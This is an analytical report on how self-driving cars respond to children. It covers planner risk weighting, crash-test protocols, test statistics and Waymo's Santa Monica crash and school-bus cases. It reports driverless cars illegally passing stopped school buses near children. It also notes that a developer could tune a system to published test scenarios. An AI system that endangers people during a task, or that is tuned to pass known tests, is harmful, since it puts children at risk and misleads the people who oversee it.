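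Extra care can also make protection more equal. On the illustrative numbers, a car that passes everyone at 25 mph exposes a child to 20 times as much risk as an adult. Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) advised the European Commission on such questions in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, Bonnefon's group demands, among other things, that vulnerable road users get a similar level of protection to everyone else, and treats life-and-death dilemmas as an extreme case of ordinary risk management. *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* also starts from equal risk but allows departures for morally compelling reasons. One is that drivers choose an activity that endangers others, while pedestrians endanger others much less.

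The distinction between predicting behaviour and valuing lives becomes less clear when the car steers. Slowing makes almost everyone nearby safer, but steering away from children may bring the car closer to an adult on the other side. While both are standing still, the children's greater chance of stepping out may justify this. If an adult and a child are already in the road and the car cannot avoid both, the same calculation may steer it towards the adult, because the software predicts that the adult will probably jump clear and the child won't. The car has then used age to decide whom to endanger, even though no one gave the child's life a higher value. A developer could remove age from the predictions once a collision is unavoidable, but the car would then ignore information that might prevent an injury.

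Harm estimates can also differ between children and adults without using age. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave age out of theirs but include the masses of the car and the person. In their formula, a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 25 mph changes the speed of a 20-kilogram child by 24.7 mph and that of a 75-kilogram adult by 23.8 mph. If the planner were given each person's mass, it would therefore treat hitting the child as slightly worse. That difference is based on the person's body, as it would be if the estimate included a child's lower chance of surviving the same impact. Counting the years of life a victim would lose is different, because it ranks people's lives by age.

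Leaving age out can also hurt children. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner discounts the risk to people who break traffic rules, partly to discourage pedestrians from running in front of cars that they know will stop. They did not test this part. A six-year-old who runs after a ball would get the same discount, even though the child isn't trying to exploit the car. The formula as printed is harsher still, because it adds only the average risk but subtracts the full discount. With ten road users and a discount of one half, putting the child in more danger would improve this part of the score. This is presumably a slip, since the paper says the planner should never seek to increase such a person's risk without any benefit. The better remedy is to give no discount to anyone who may be a child, which requires the planner to take age into account.

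Someone also has to choose the weights. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their tests, left the final values to public agreement, and suggested that individual users might have some choice. HKUST says its system could put more emphasis on traffic flow in countries that prefer it. A passenger who chose a setting that saved time would be imposing a risk on the child at the kerb, who has no say, so there is a good case for a minimum level of caution that passengers cannot change. Passengers might accept such a minimum. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) reports a representative German survey in which people were willing to take on some risk themselves to benefit other road users.

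### The costs of too much caution

The most obvious danger of slowing down is a collision from behind. Suppose a driver follows one second behind the self-driving car at 25 mph, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes exactly as the car did. If the car slows gently to 15 mph, the gap shrinks from 11.2 metres to 4.5 and the cars don't collide. If it brakes hard to a stop because a child has run out, the driver behind hits it at about 20 mph. Slowing early therefore reduces this danger whenever it makes an emergency stop unnecessary, and the greater danger comes from braking hard for a false alarm.

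Delay is a more constant drawback. A car that slowed for 60 metres at 20 places along a trip would lose about a minute and a half, and so would a bus or ambulance stuck behind it. Some drivers would overtake, possibly passing the children faster and with a worse view of them than if the car had not slowed. If passengers grew impatient and went back to driving themselves, children would be exposed to more drivers like those in Auckland.

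A planner that accepts no risk may not move. Engineers call this the freezing robot problem, and Geisslinger and colleagues cite it as a reason any car on the road has to accept some chance of a collision. At the teacher's line, the car might wait for her to cross while she waits for it to pass. The example requirement avoids this by letting the car pass a waiting group slowly. Hu and colleagues describe the same trade-off in training, where too much fear makes the car drive too cautiously and too little exposes it to catastrophic failures.

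These drawbacks are a reason to slow selectively. If the car drove very slowly past every pedestrian, most of the delay would come from slowing for adults who were never going to step out. A planner that can tell a probable child from a definite adult can slow the car mainly near probable children, which prevents far more harm for the same few minutes of delay.

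## Testing the response before release

A developer can measure on a closed track whether a car slows more for a probable child than for a definite adult. The established tests with child dummies measure only how well a car brakes once a child is already crossing in front of it, so a car that never slows in advance can pass them.

### A dummy from behind parked cars

The most detailed public test comes from Euro NCAP, a voluntary European programme that rates the safety of new cars. Under its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), a child dummy crosses from behind two parked vehicles while the car approaches at 10 to 60 km/h (6 to 37 mph), in steps of 10 km/h. Testers time the dummy so that a car that didn't brake would hit it at a point a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way across the car's front. With day and night versions, that makes 36 combinations.

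Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) has the dummy start 4 metres from the point of impact and cross 1 metre in front of the nearer parked vehicle, a small family car. A small SUV is parked behind that car, and the test car passes with 1 metre of side clearance.

A car gets full marks for stopping before it touches the dummy, and fewer marks the faster it is going when it hits. The manufacturer predicts the result for each combination, and the laboratory checks five by day and five at night. The tolerance is 2 km/h, so a very light touch can count as a stop. The child test is worth up to 2.5 of the 60 points for avoiding frontal collisions.

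Euro NCAP describes the child as running, but the dummy moves at only 5 km/h, or 1.4 metres per second. That is about the walking speed of the children filmed in Osijek, and roughly half the average running speed of the Austrian six-year-olds. The running adult dummy in the same protocol moves at 8 km/h.

The table below shows how much this matters. The assumed car is 1.8 metres wide, detects the child at the outer edge of the parked vehicles, and would hit the child with the centre of its front. It responds after 0.3 seconds, the quick computer's delay, and brakes at 8 metres per second squared.

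| Car's speed | Child at 5 km/h | Child at 8 km/h | Child at 10.8 km/h (3 m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | Stops | Stops | Hits at 4 km/h |
| 40 km/h | Stops | Hits at 18 km/h | Hits at 29 km/h |
| 60 km/h | Just stops | Hits at 41 km/h | Hits at 49 km/h |

As an extra check, Euro NCAP may run the child dummy at 8 km/h, but a car passes with any result above the lowest of five bands. A car could therefore get full marks when tested at 60 km/h and still hit a running child at 49 km/h.

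The American standard, FMVSS 127, has a stricter pass mark. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the online text of the regulation, requires that the car not touch the pedestrian dummy and that its automatic braking work at any speed between 10 and 73 km/h. In the child scenario, which takes place in daylight, the dummy crosses from the right at 5 km/h from behind parked vehicles, and the car approaches at any speed from 10 to 50 km/h.

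Manufacturers have until September 2029 to meet the standard, which the road safety agency NHTSA issued in May 2024. In November 2024, the agency corrected an error in the obstructed-pedestrian scenario, as NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* records. A carmakers' association challenged the standard in court in January 2025, and National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the case has been on hold since that February.

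On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) says the agency cited tests in which current systems struggled at high speeds and in low light. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* and Land Line's *NHTSA* describe the extension as settled, but the FenderBender article also identifies the document as a notice of proposed rulemaking. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA finalizes the change.

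American insurers run a similar test through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. According to the institute's *Front crash prevention*, a child dummy crosses from behind parked vehicles in daylight while the car approaches at 12 or 25 mph.

In all these tests, the tester chooses the approach speed. Under the Euro NCAP protocol, the car must stay between the test speed and 1 km/h above it until it brakes, warns the driver or intervenes in some other way. In crossing tests, this period begins half a second after the child dummy reaches a steady speed. The test area must also be clear of bystanders and street furniture that might affect the sensors, so the car has no school sign or waiting schoolchildren to respond to.

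Fixing the starting speed makes sense when testing a car with a human driver, because the driver chooses the speed and the braking system is a backup. In a self-driving car, the system under test also chooses the speed, so a test that starts at 40 km/h gives no credit to a car that would have passed the parked vehicles at 15 km/h.

### Comparing the car with a model driver

Some developers and regulators compare a self-driving car with a reference driver, the mathematical model of a human introduced earlier. Waymo's model, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), represents a driver who is sober and always looking at the danger. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company uses it.

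The comparison begins with a scenario in which another road user does something surprising and the car must brake or swerve urgently. Waymo collects these scenarios from human crashes and near misses, its own test driving and expert judgement. It then uses a surprise-based framework by Engström and colleagues to work out when a model driver would respond. The model driver starts by expecting, for example, that a child will stay on the pavement. Once the child's movement contradicts this, evidence builds up until the driver gives up the expectation and acts. The more gradually the evidence builds, the longer the response takes, so the model driver's reaction time varies with the situation.

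Next, Waymo simulates the model driver braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best outcome, whereas a real driver has to choose without knowing how each will turn out. Finally, Waymo compares the self-driving car's collisions and risk of serious injury with the model driver's across groups of similar scenarios. The car must do at least as well in each group, but not in every scenario.

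The NIEON model is a demanding benchmark for emergency responses. Kusano and colleagues say that no human driver matches it, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road. In reconstructions of real fatal collisions where the driver was responding to somebody else's action, the model prevented 84% of the serious injury risk. They also acknowledge that applying it to some scenarios takes expert judgement. For children, much depends on what the driver expects at the start. A driver who half expects a child to run should be less surprised, and respond sooner, than one who assumes the child will wait.

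UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, uses a simpler model. The skilled driver in this model notices another car cutting in once that car has moved 0.375 metres sideways from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, then 0.75 seconds to start braking and 0.6 seconds more to reach full braking of about 7.6 metres per second squared. A later version of the regulation adds a second model, which can brake gently before the danger becomes acute.

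### Whose approach speed?

Under Regulation 157, the model driver starts at the same speed as the system under test, because that speed is part of the scenario's definition. For NIEON, Kusano and colleagues name two components, the response time and the evasive manoeuvre. Neither determines the driver's speed on an ordinary street before anything has happened, so the scenario has to set the approach speed. The natural choice is the self-driving car's own speed, since otherwise the comparison would reflect differences in starting speed as well as in the quality of the response.

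With that choice, the comparison cannot show that the car arrived too fast. Suppose a child appears 13 metres ahead and the model driver has the timings from Regulation 157, which are plausible for an attentive human, although they were not designed for pedestrians. The self-driving car brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a half-second delay, as in the first examples.

| Driver | Approach speed | Result |
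|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | 25 mph | Hits the child at about 10 mph |
| Model driver at the car's speed | 25 mph | Hits the child at nearly 25 mph |
| Model driver who slowed beforehand | 15 mph | Stops just short of the child |

The self-driving car does much better than a human who starts at the same speed, but it hits a child whom a human with slower reactions would have avoided by slowing down earlier. Waymo's claim that an attentive driver would have hit the child in Santa Monica at about 14 mph raises the same question of whether that driver would have slowed down earlier.

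To let the model driver choose its own approach speed, testers would also need a model of how a careful driver approaches waiting children. Until someone builds and justifies one, they can measure the car's slowing directly.

### The same street with different people

To test whether a car slows down in anticipation, testers can keep the street layout the same and change only whether the dummies waiting at the kerb represent children or adults. The dummies stand still, so the car has no need for emergency braking, and any difference in its behaviour must come from how it assesses them.

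| Waiting at the kerb | What the runs show |
|---|---|
| Nobody | How much the car slows for the parked cars alone |
| One adult | How much it slows for any pedestrian |
| One child | How much more it slows for a child than for an adult |
| A teacher and ten children, some hidden | Whether it recognises a supervised line |
| Eleven adults, some hidden | Whether it slows for children or just for a crowd |

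The tester runs all five versions as a matched set, with the same light, weather, parked cars and software, then changes the conditions and runs another set. The order within each set should be random, so that warming brakes or fading daylight don't affect one version more than the others. The child and adult dummies should wear similar clothes, unlike the pedestrians in the simulator experiment by Ābele and colleagues.

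In each run, the tester records the approach speed ten metres before the first visible person, the smallest side clearance and the point where the car starts slowing. The tester can take that point as the place where the car's speed first falls 1 mph below its speed at the same place in the matching run with nobody there. A car that follows the example requirement with gentle braking starts slowing about 36 metres before the teacher. One that doesn't react until 25 metres away can still reach 10 mph in time, but only by braking at 3.5 metres per second squared. Its approach speed would meet the requirement, but the point where it started slowing would show that it had recognised the class late.

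The runs with nobody at the kerb also detect a car that passes the other runs only because it drives slowly everywhere. FMVSS 127 has a similar check for false alarms, in which the car drives over a steel plate and must not brake noticeably. Slowing for the lone adult is harder to judge, because the car may be unsure whether the adult is a child, and the earlier calculation suggested that it should often slow in that case.

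One of the dummies should step into the road in a few randomly chosen runs. This checks that the car can stop from the speed it chose itself, which the standard tests never do.

### How many runs are enough

Average differences are fairly cheap to measure. If s is the standard deviation of the difference between matched runs and d is the smallest average difference worth finding, the number of sets needed is about

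n = 7.84·s²/d²

If the difference in speed between child and adult runs has a standard deviation of 3 mph, the tester needs about 71 sets of runs for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 1 mph at the usual 5% significance level. About 24 sets would be enough to detect a difference of 2.8 km/h (1.7 mph), the amount by which traffic in Auckland slowed for waiting children.

A good average can hide serious failures. A car that slows by 15 mph in 95% of runs and not at all in the rest still slows by more than 14 mph on average. The tester therefore also has to count failures, such as runs in which the car passes the children at more than 10 mph.

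If the car fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A car that fails on 1% of runs therefore has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, so 300 clean runs support a failure rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, n clean runs support a failure rate below 3/n, so supporting a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs.

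A single failure in 300 runs doesn't prove that the true rate is above 1%, but the tester would then need about 475 runs in total, with no further failures, to support the same claim. The plan should allow for these extra runs before testing starts, because even a car with a true failure rate of 0.5% has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 300 runs.

A failure here means that the car doesn't slow enough for a class of children who will almost certainly stay on the pavement, so a 1% failure rate is far less serious than it would be if every failure meant hitting a child. On the earlier guess, slowing from 25 to 15 mph prevents a collision on one pass in 50,000, so a car that fails to slow on 1% of passes misses that benefit about once in five million passes. A few hundred test runs can reveal a weakness that would take millions of ordinary passes to show up as a collision, which is a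 strong practical reason to test anticipatory slowing directly.

The calculation holds only if the runs are independent and resemble the streets where the car will operate. Repeating one simulated scene 300 times adds almost no evidence if the software responds identically each time. The tester has to vary the light, clothes, spacing and parked cars, and the result applies only to the range of conditions tested, so passing every run on dry June afternoons is little evidence of how the car will respond on a wet November morning.

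### Giving machines a hazard perception test

Software could be given the test of anticipation that human drivers already take, in which they watch video clips and click when they see a hazard. A vision-language model could watch the clips and report when it sees a hazard. For a complete driving system, the tester could feed in the video and count a click when the system's planned speed falls 10% below the speed of the car that filmed the clip.

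The models that Al Maruf and colleagues tested on still photographs in 2026 spotted hazards hardly better than a program that always answered "yes". In the British hazard perception test for learner drivers, a candidate who clicks continuously or in a pattern gets no points for that clip. A machine test needs a similar safeguard, preferably matched clips with and without the hazard. If a system responds to 90% of clips showing a class of schoolchildren waiting and to 85% of clips of the same street without them, the difference of five percentage points is a better measure of its response to the children than the 90%.

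The British hazard perception test would also reward responding too late, because it gives points only for responses made after a hazard starts to develop. Software that detects small movements quickly could score very well without ever slowing for children who are standing still. A version for self-driving cars would need clips in which the car should respond before anybody moves, and a panel of careful drivers would have to agree on when it should respond.

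Even a well-designed version of the test might not predict how the car drives. The known link between test scores and crashes comes from human drivers, who have similar eyes and reflexes and use the same judgement in the test as on the road. Developers would have to establish the link again for software by checking whether systems with better scores also slow earlier on the test track.

In a film, the camera also keeps moving forward at its original speed when the system slows down. Simulation avoids this problem. Luo and colleagues' 2026 experiment with reconstructed streets is closer to a useful hazard test for machines because it scored the path each network planned and included matching scenes with no pedestrian.

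### How a test can mislead

A child dummy moves much more regularly than a child. Euro NCAP keeps its dummy's speed within 0.2 km/h of the target and its path within 5 centimetres, and the IIHS dummy rides on a platform while a motor moves its legs. Neither hesitates, turns back or follows a friend. Dummies standing in a line to test anticipation don't fidget or lean out to look, as real children do. A car that uses such movements to recognise children might slow less for dummies than for real children, while a car trained on pictures of dummies might slow more for them. The developer can check for both problems by running the perception software on recordings of dummies and real children. If it labels 95% of the dummies as children but only 70% of real children of the same height and at the same distance, the track results make the car look better than it is.

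Familiar scenarios cause a similar problem, because Euro NCAP publishes the speeds, distances and parked-car sizes, and a manufacturer can tune its system to them. Choosing ten combinations at random doesn't help much if all 36 are known in advance. The programme partly addresses this with extra checks, such as starting the dummy a metre closer, having it emerge between the parked vehicles, and swapping the positions of the SUV and the smaller car. For the matched-run test, an outside tester should keep some street layouts secret and retire them after use, since a developer who has seen a failure will train the next version on it.

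Simulators can supply thousands of layouts, but many lack realistic children, including those used for *VLM-VPI* and for Wang and colleagues' planner. Adding more of these simulations makes the results more precise but no more relevant to a child who runs.

Recorded sensor data has a different limitation, which is that it shows the scene only as the recording car approached it, at a particular speed. Kusano and colleagues say that Waymo has built its simulations mainly from data collected on a test track, which preserves realistic sensor noise. If new software slows 20 metres earlier, the car should see the gap between the parked cars from places and at times that the recording doesn't cover, and the simulator has to generate the missing view. Kusano and colleagues report that Waymo increasingly uses such synthetic data. Tests of early slowing depend on it more than tests of emergency braking,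 because the car departs from the recording sooner.

Combining test results can also hide the risk to children. Waymo groups scenarios by the type of conflict and the type of road user. Suppose 95 scenarios in a pedestrian group involve adults and five involve children, with the same injury risk for the model driver in each. If the self-driving car reduces the risk by 10% for adults and doubles it for children, its average risk is still 4.5% lower than the model's. The car would pass the test for the group as a whole, so a tester has to report the results for children separately.

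## Judging cars already on the road

Testers on a track can compare how a self-driving car responds to a child at the kerb in one run and an adult in the next. Nobody arranges such comparisons on public roads, so anyone judging a car there has to rely on crashes, traffic violations and injury rates. Waymo's record includes all three, and one of the crashes was a collision outside a school.

### The crash in Santa Monica

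*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives a preliminary account of a Waymo car's collision with a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB investigates American transport accidents and recommends changes, but does not regulate carmakers. At about 8.30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school. It turned left into 24th Street and drove north with nobody on board. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for the stop sign at the corner. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle on the side away from the Waymo, went towards the front of that vehicle and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban.

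The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier the car had left a stretch with a 15 mph limit. Both stretches were school zones.

A Suburban is about 1.9 metres tall, so it would have hidden the girl until she reached its outer edge. She came from the car's left and the right side of its front hit her, so she had nearly got across. At a running speed of 3 metres per second, she would have cleared the car in perhaps another fifth of a second.

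The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, described the scene differently when it opened an investigation five days after the crash. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) states that the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV, and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The NTSB's account came later and draws on video from the school and the car, so it is probably more accurate about the SUV. The difference affects what a careful driver should have expected. Double-parked cars near a school at half past eight are a strong sign that children are getting out, stronger than a queue at a stop sign, although parents stuck in a queue outside a school may well let their children out early.

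Neither agency has announced a conclusion. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, updated in April 2026, lists the crash as an ongoing case, and the board's account was still marked preliminary in September. The board has not determined a probable cause, although some local coverage has said it cleared the car. NHTSA's investigation, PE26001, also seems to be open. A Reuters story of 9 November, republished by Claims Journal as *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), mentions it without reporting an outcome.

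### The 14 mph claim

Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. It adds that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

Waymo published the figure without the calculation, but we can roughly reconstruct what it implies from the earlier formula for impact speed. The square of the speed fell by 17² − 6² = 253 for the Waymo and would fall by 17² − 14² = 93 for the imagined human driver. If both brake at 7 metres per second squared, the Waymo brakes for 3.6 metres before the impact and the human for 1.3 metres. The human must therefore start braking 2.3 metres later, which takes 0.3 seconds at 17 mph.

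The claimed difference between a computer and an attentive person seems plausible, as far as it goes. It also matters to the girl, because a car hitting her at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy it would have at 14 mph.

But the comparison appears to assume that the human driver starts at the same speed as the car. NHTSA is asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" before the girl appeared, given that it was close to the school at drop-off time and had young pedestrians around it. Waymo could be right about the 14 mph even if its car approached too fast.

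NHTSA has asked about Waymo's caution, which is a higher standard than whether it was at fault. Commentators have mostly discussed matters other than caution. *It did brake* (electrive, 2026) criticises Waymo for expressing no regret towards the child or her family. Lee (2026), in *The feds are probing Waymo's behavior around school children*, thought it unclear whether Waymo was at fault.

### How much slower would have been enough

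If the Waymo had approached more slowly and braked just as hard from the same point, the square of its speed in mph would still have fallen by up to 253 before it reached the girl. It would therefore have stopped short of her from any speed below 15.9 mph, the square root of 253. On Waymo's own figures, approaching about 1 mph more slowly would have been enough to prevent the collision.

This calculation assumes constant braking and that the girl came into view at the same distance ahead of the car. It also relies on Waymo's figure for the impact speed, because the NTSB confirms the 17 mph but gives no speed at impact. If the car actually hit her at 10 mph, the threshold would fall to 13.7 mph. But a slower car covers less ground during its response delay, leaving it more room to brake, which raises the threshold slightly.

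The table below includes that effect. It uses the earlier half-second delay for the car and a delay 0.3 seconds longer for the human, which implies that the girl was 7.4 metres ahead when she came into view.

| Approach speed | Self-driving car | Attentive human |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | Hits her at 22 mph | Hits her at 25 mph |
| 20 mph | Hits her at 14 mph | Hits her at nearly 20 mph |
| 17 mph | Hits her at 6 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
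| 15 mph | Stops | Hits her at 9 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops | Stops |

As in the earlier comparison with a model driver, a human avoids the collision by approaching more slowly, here at 13 mph compared with the car's 17 mph. If the car had kept to the 15 mph limit of the zone it had just left, it would have stopped about 85 centimetres short of her.

Waymo deserves credit for its car's speed, which was 8 mph below the limit. A car at the limit would have hit the girl at more than 20 mph whoever was driving (see the top of the table). Judging by the drivers in Auckland, plenty of people would have been no more careful than the Waymo. But the standard in the British and UN rules is a careful and competent driver, who would arguably pass a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time at 10 mph. If the queue was 35 metres long, this would have taken about three seconds longer than passing it at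 17 mph.

It also matters why the car was doing 17 mph. It may have been holding its speed down because children were nearby, in which case the software showed some caution but misjudged how much was needed. Or it may have been speeding up after leaving the 15 mph stretch, since going from 15 to 17 mph over 12 metres takes an acceleration of only about 0.5 metres per second squared, which a passenger would barely notice. In that case the software was responding to the speed limits on its map and not to the children, and the car would have been going faster still a second or two later.

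A record of the car's actual speed and its planner's target speed over the previous ten seconds would probably settle this. NHTSA has asked Waymo for video that shows the car's planned paths, its predictions for other road users, and its speed and acceleration. It has also asked how the cars "detect and classify children and groups of children". Waymo has replied, but the public copy of its reply is blank under each of these questions.

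A speed of 15.9 mph would have spared this particular child, but that doesn't make it a safe speed for streets like this one. If she had come into view a metre closer to the car, it would have needed to be doing less than 15 mph, and two metres closer, about 13 mph. A single crash can reveal a weakness that a developer should look for elsewhere, but we can't tell from it how often Waymo's cars pass school queues at 17 mph or at 10 mph.

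### Driving past school buses

American school buses flash red lights and swing out a stop arm when children are getting on or off, and every state requires drivers to stop for them, as CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports. Because the law sets how much caution is appropriate near a stopped school bus, a car doesn't have to recognise a child, predict whether one will run into the road or work out what a parked van may be hiding.

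Waymo's cars have driven past stopped school buses many times. The first case to attract NHTSA's attention was in Atlanta in September 2025. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a Waymo came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus, crossed in front of it close to students getting off, and turned left around it past the stop arm.

Waymo explained one cause when it recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles that December. The cars are designed not to obstruct priority vehicles, which include school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, when a car had stopped or was stopping for a school bus, the software sometimes treated it as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo knew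 of 12 citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions.

This case illustrates why a planner needs some fixed rules. The planner weighed staying stopped against moving out of the way, and a change in its predictions was enough to make the car move. If the planner had discarded every manoeuvre that passed an active stop arm, a mistaken prediction about the bus could not have set the car moving. The remedy is a step towards such a rule, because the updated software no longer prioritises moving out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing.

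The recall probably did not cover every cause. The August release did not reach most of the fleet until mid-September, but the Austin school district's count of Waymo violations goes back to the first week of classes in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026). Waymo's chronology mentions "increased rates" of passing buses that autumn, which implies that its cars had passed buses before. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, complained that the cars treated a bus like a stop sign, which drivers may pass after halting, although they may not pass an active school bus.

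Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025. In early December the district lent it seven buses and a car park for four hours of tests with two Waymo cars, and Hafezizadeh says two or three more violations followed. In one, on 19 December, a Waymo slowed but did not fully stop while an adult and a child were crossing to a bus, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026). Children were visible in seven of the 22 incidents the district's cameras had recorded by then. A car park is a reasonable place to test whether the cars can recognise different makes of bus and patterns of lights, but it lacks the passing traffic and blocked views of a real street.

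### The wrong answer from Michigan

The incident on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a bus picking up students on a wide Austin street, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An oncoming Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then went past the bus.

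The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to one of Waymo's remote assistants, who advise its cars. While it waited, a fourth driver went past. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The driver behind followed it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, including the Waymo.

The software did the difficult part correctly by detecting the bus, stopping and registering its own uncertainty. It then gave an assistant's mistaken "No" more weight than the evidence from its own cameras. Suppose the software was 90% sure that the bus's signals were active, and that assistants wrongly answer "No" one time in 50 when signals are active. Even if assistants are always right when the signals are off, a "No" would still leave a 15% chance that the bus was loading children. That is far too high to justify driving on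 when waiting would take perhaps half a minute.

A developer can reduce the risk by making the car stay where it is after a "Yes" and move after a "No" only if that answer matches the car's own view of the lights and arm, or if a second person gives the same answer. The same principle applied to the teacher's gestures. NHTSA had asked Waymo about the role of remote assistance near school buses on 3 December, nearly six weeks before the incident. The NTSB lists this case as ongoing too.

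### What the number of violations can show

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first school-bus investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether Waymo's fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). A query is a request for information and does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

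Most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it had made each car much less likely to pass a bus, so the majority is limited evidence that the fix failed. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the fix had lasted nearly a year by the time the query opened. The fleet may also have met more buses in that time.

The Austin figures allow a rough check of the fix in its first few weeks. The district had issued Waymo 20 citations by 1 December, over roughly 15 weeks of school, and recorded four more violations by 12 January. Allowing for the Christmas holidays, those four came in about four school weeks, when the earlier rate would have produced five. These numbers are too small to show whether the fix made any difference in that period, but it clearly did not end the problem.

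Waymo says it has "received no citations since March 2026" (quoted in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times, 2026). If so, later changes may have worked. But that period includes a summer holiday, when few school buses run, and a citation requires a camera on the bus and a police officer who reviews the video. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, while other cities may have cameras on fewer of theirs, so a full school year without citations in Austin would be good evidence that the changes worked.

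Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. Austin has issued more than 7,000 citations for it, and Waymo's 24 equal about a third of one per cent of that number. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the school district's police, conceded that this looks like a small share. But he added that about 98% of people cited in the first half of the school year did not receive a second citation.

Pickford's comparison is slightly unfair, because Waymo owns a whole fleet, and a car that carries passengers all day meets more buses than one driven to work and back. A proper comparison would need the number of stopped buses that each group met. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said the company's cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week across the country, but he did not say how many of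 the buses had their lights flashing. NHTSA has asked Waymo how many times each vehicle has encountered a stopped school bus.

Pickford is nonetheless right that a person who pays a fine remembers it, while every car in a fleet runs the same software and repeats the same mistake until the developer corrects it. This matters more than the rate. But a correction that works reaches every car within days, and no system of fines could correct 7,000 drivers that quickly.

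Violations are useful evidence because they happen far more often than collisions with children and don't require anybody to get hurt. Each one shows the car doing something dangerous where children are likely to be. However, they cover only what the law defines precisely. A Waymo that passes a school bus's stop arm at 5 mph has committed a violation, but one that passes the teacher and her ten pupils at the 25 mph speed limit may never appear in anyone's records.

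In November 2025, Austin's school district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. The district says Waymo refused. The demand would have removed the cars for more than eight hours of every school day, and some of their passengers would have driven themselves past the same buses instead. Still, when a developer has announced a fix and the violations continue, a temporary restriction near bus routes seems reasonable while the cause is investigated.

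### What the injury rates leave out

Waymo's best evidence is its overall injury record. In June 2026, it published an analysis of more than 220 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver, up to the end of March, in five of the areas where it operates. Its cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers in the same areas, and 94% fewer that caused serious or fatal injuries, regardless of who was at fault. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, or 87 fewer than human drivers would have had.

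According to Waymo, an earlier paper based on 56.7 million miles showed a similar reduction for pedestrians, 92%. Unlike Waymo's 14 mph claim, these injury rates reflect approach speed as well as braking, because a car that approaches too fast will eventually hit more people. It is hard to see how Waymo's cars could have such a record if they were generally reckless around pedestrians.

The comparison has limits. Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Within those areas, they may also meet fewer children than other cars do, for instance if they spend more time in city centres at night and less on school runs.

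The pedestrian figure combines all ages and is based on few crashes. If 87 fewer crashes is a 93% reduction, human drivers would have had about 94, and Waymo had six or seven. If we treat the human figure as exact and allow only for chance in Waymo's count, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 85% and 98%, which is excellent even at the lower end.

How Waymo's cars compare with human drivers around children depends on what share of those 94 crashes would have involved children. If it was 10%, or about nine crashes, Waymo's cars injured fewer children than human drivers would have, even if every pedestrian they injured was a child. If it was 5%, or about five crashes, the same record could come from cars that were worse than human drivers around children and nearly perfect around adults. The published average does not rule this out, though it is unlikely.

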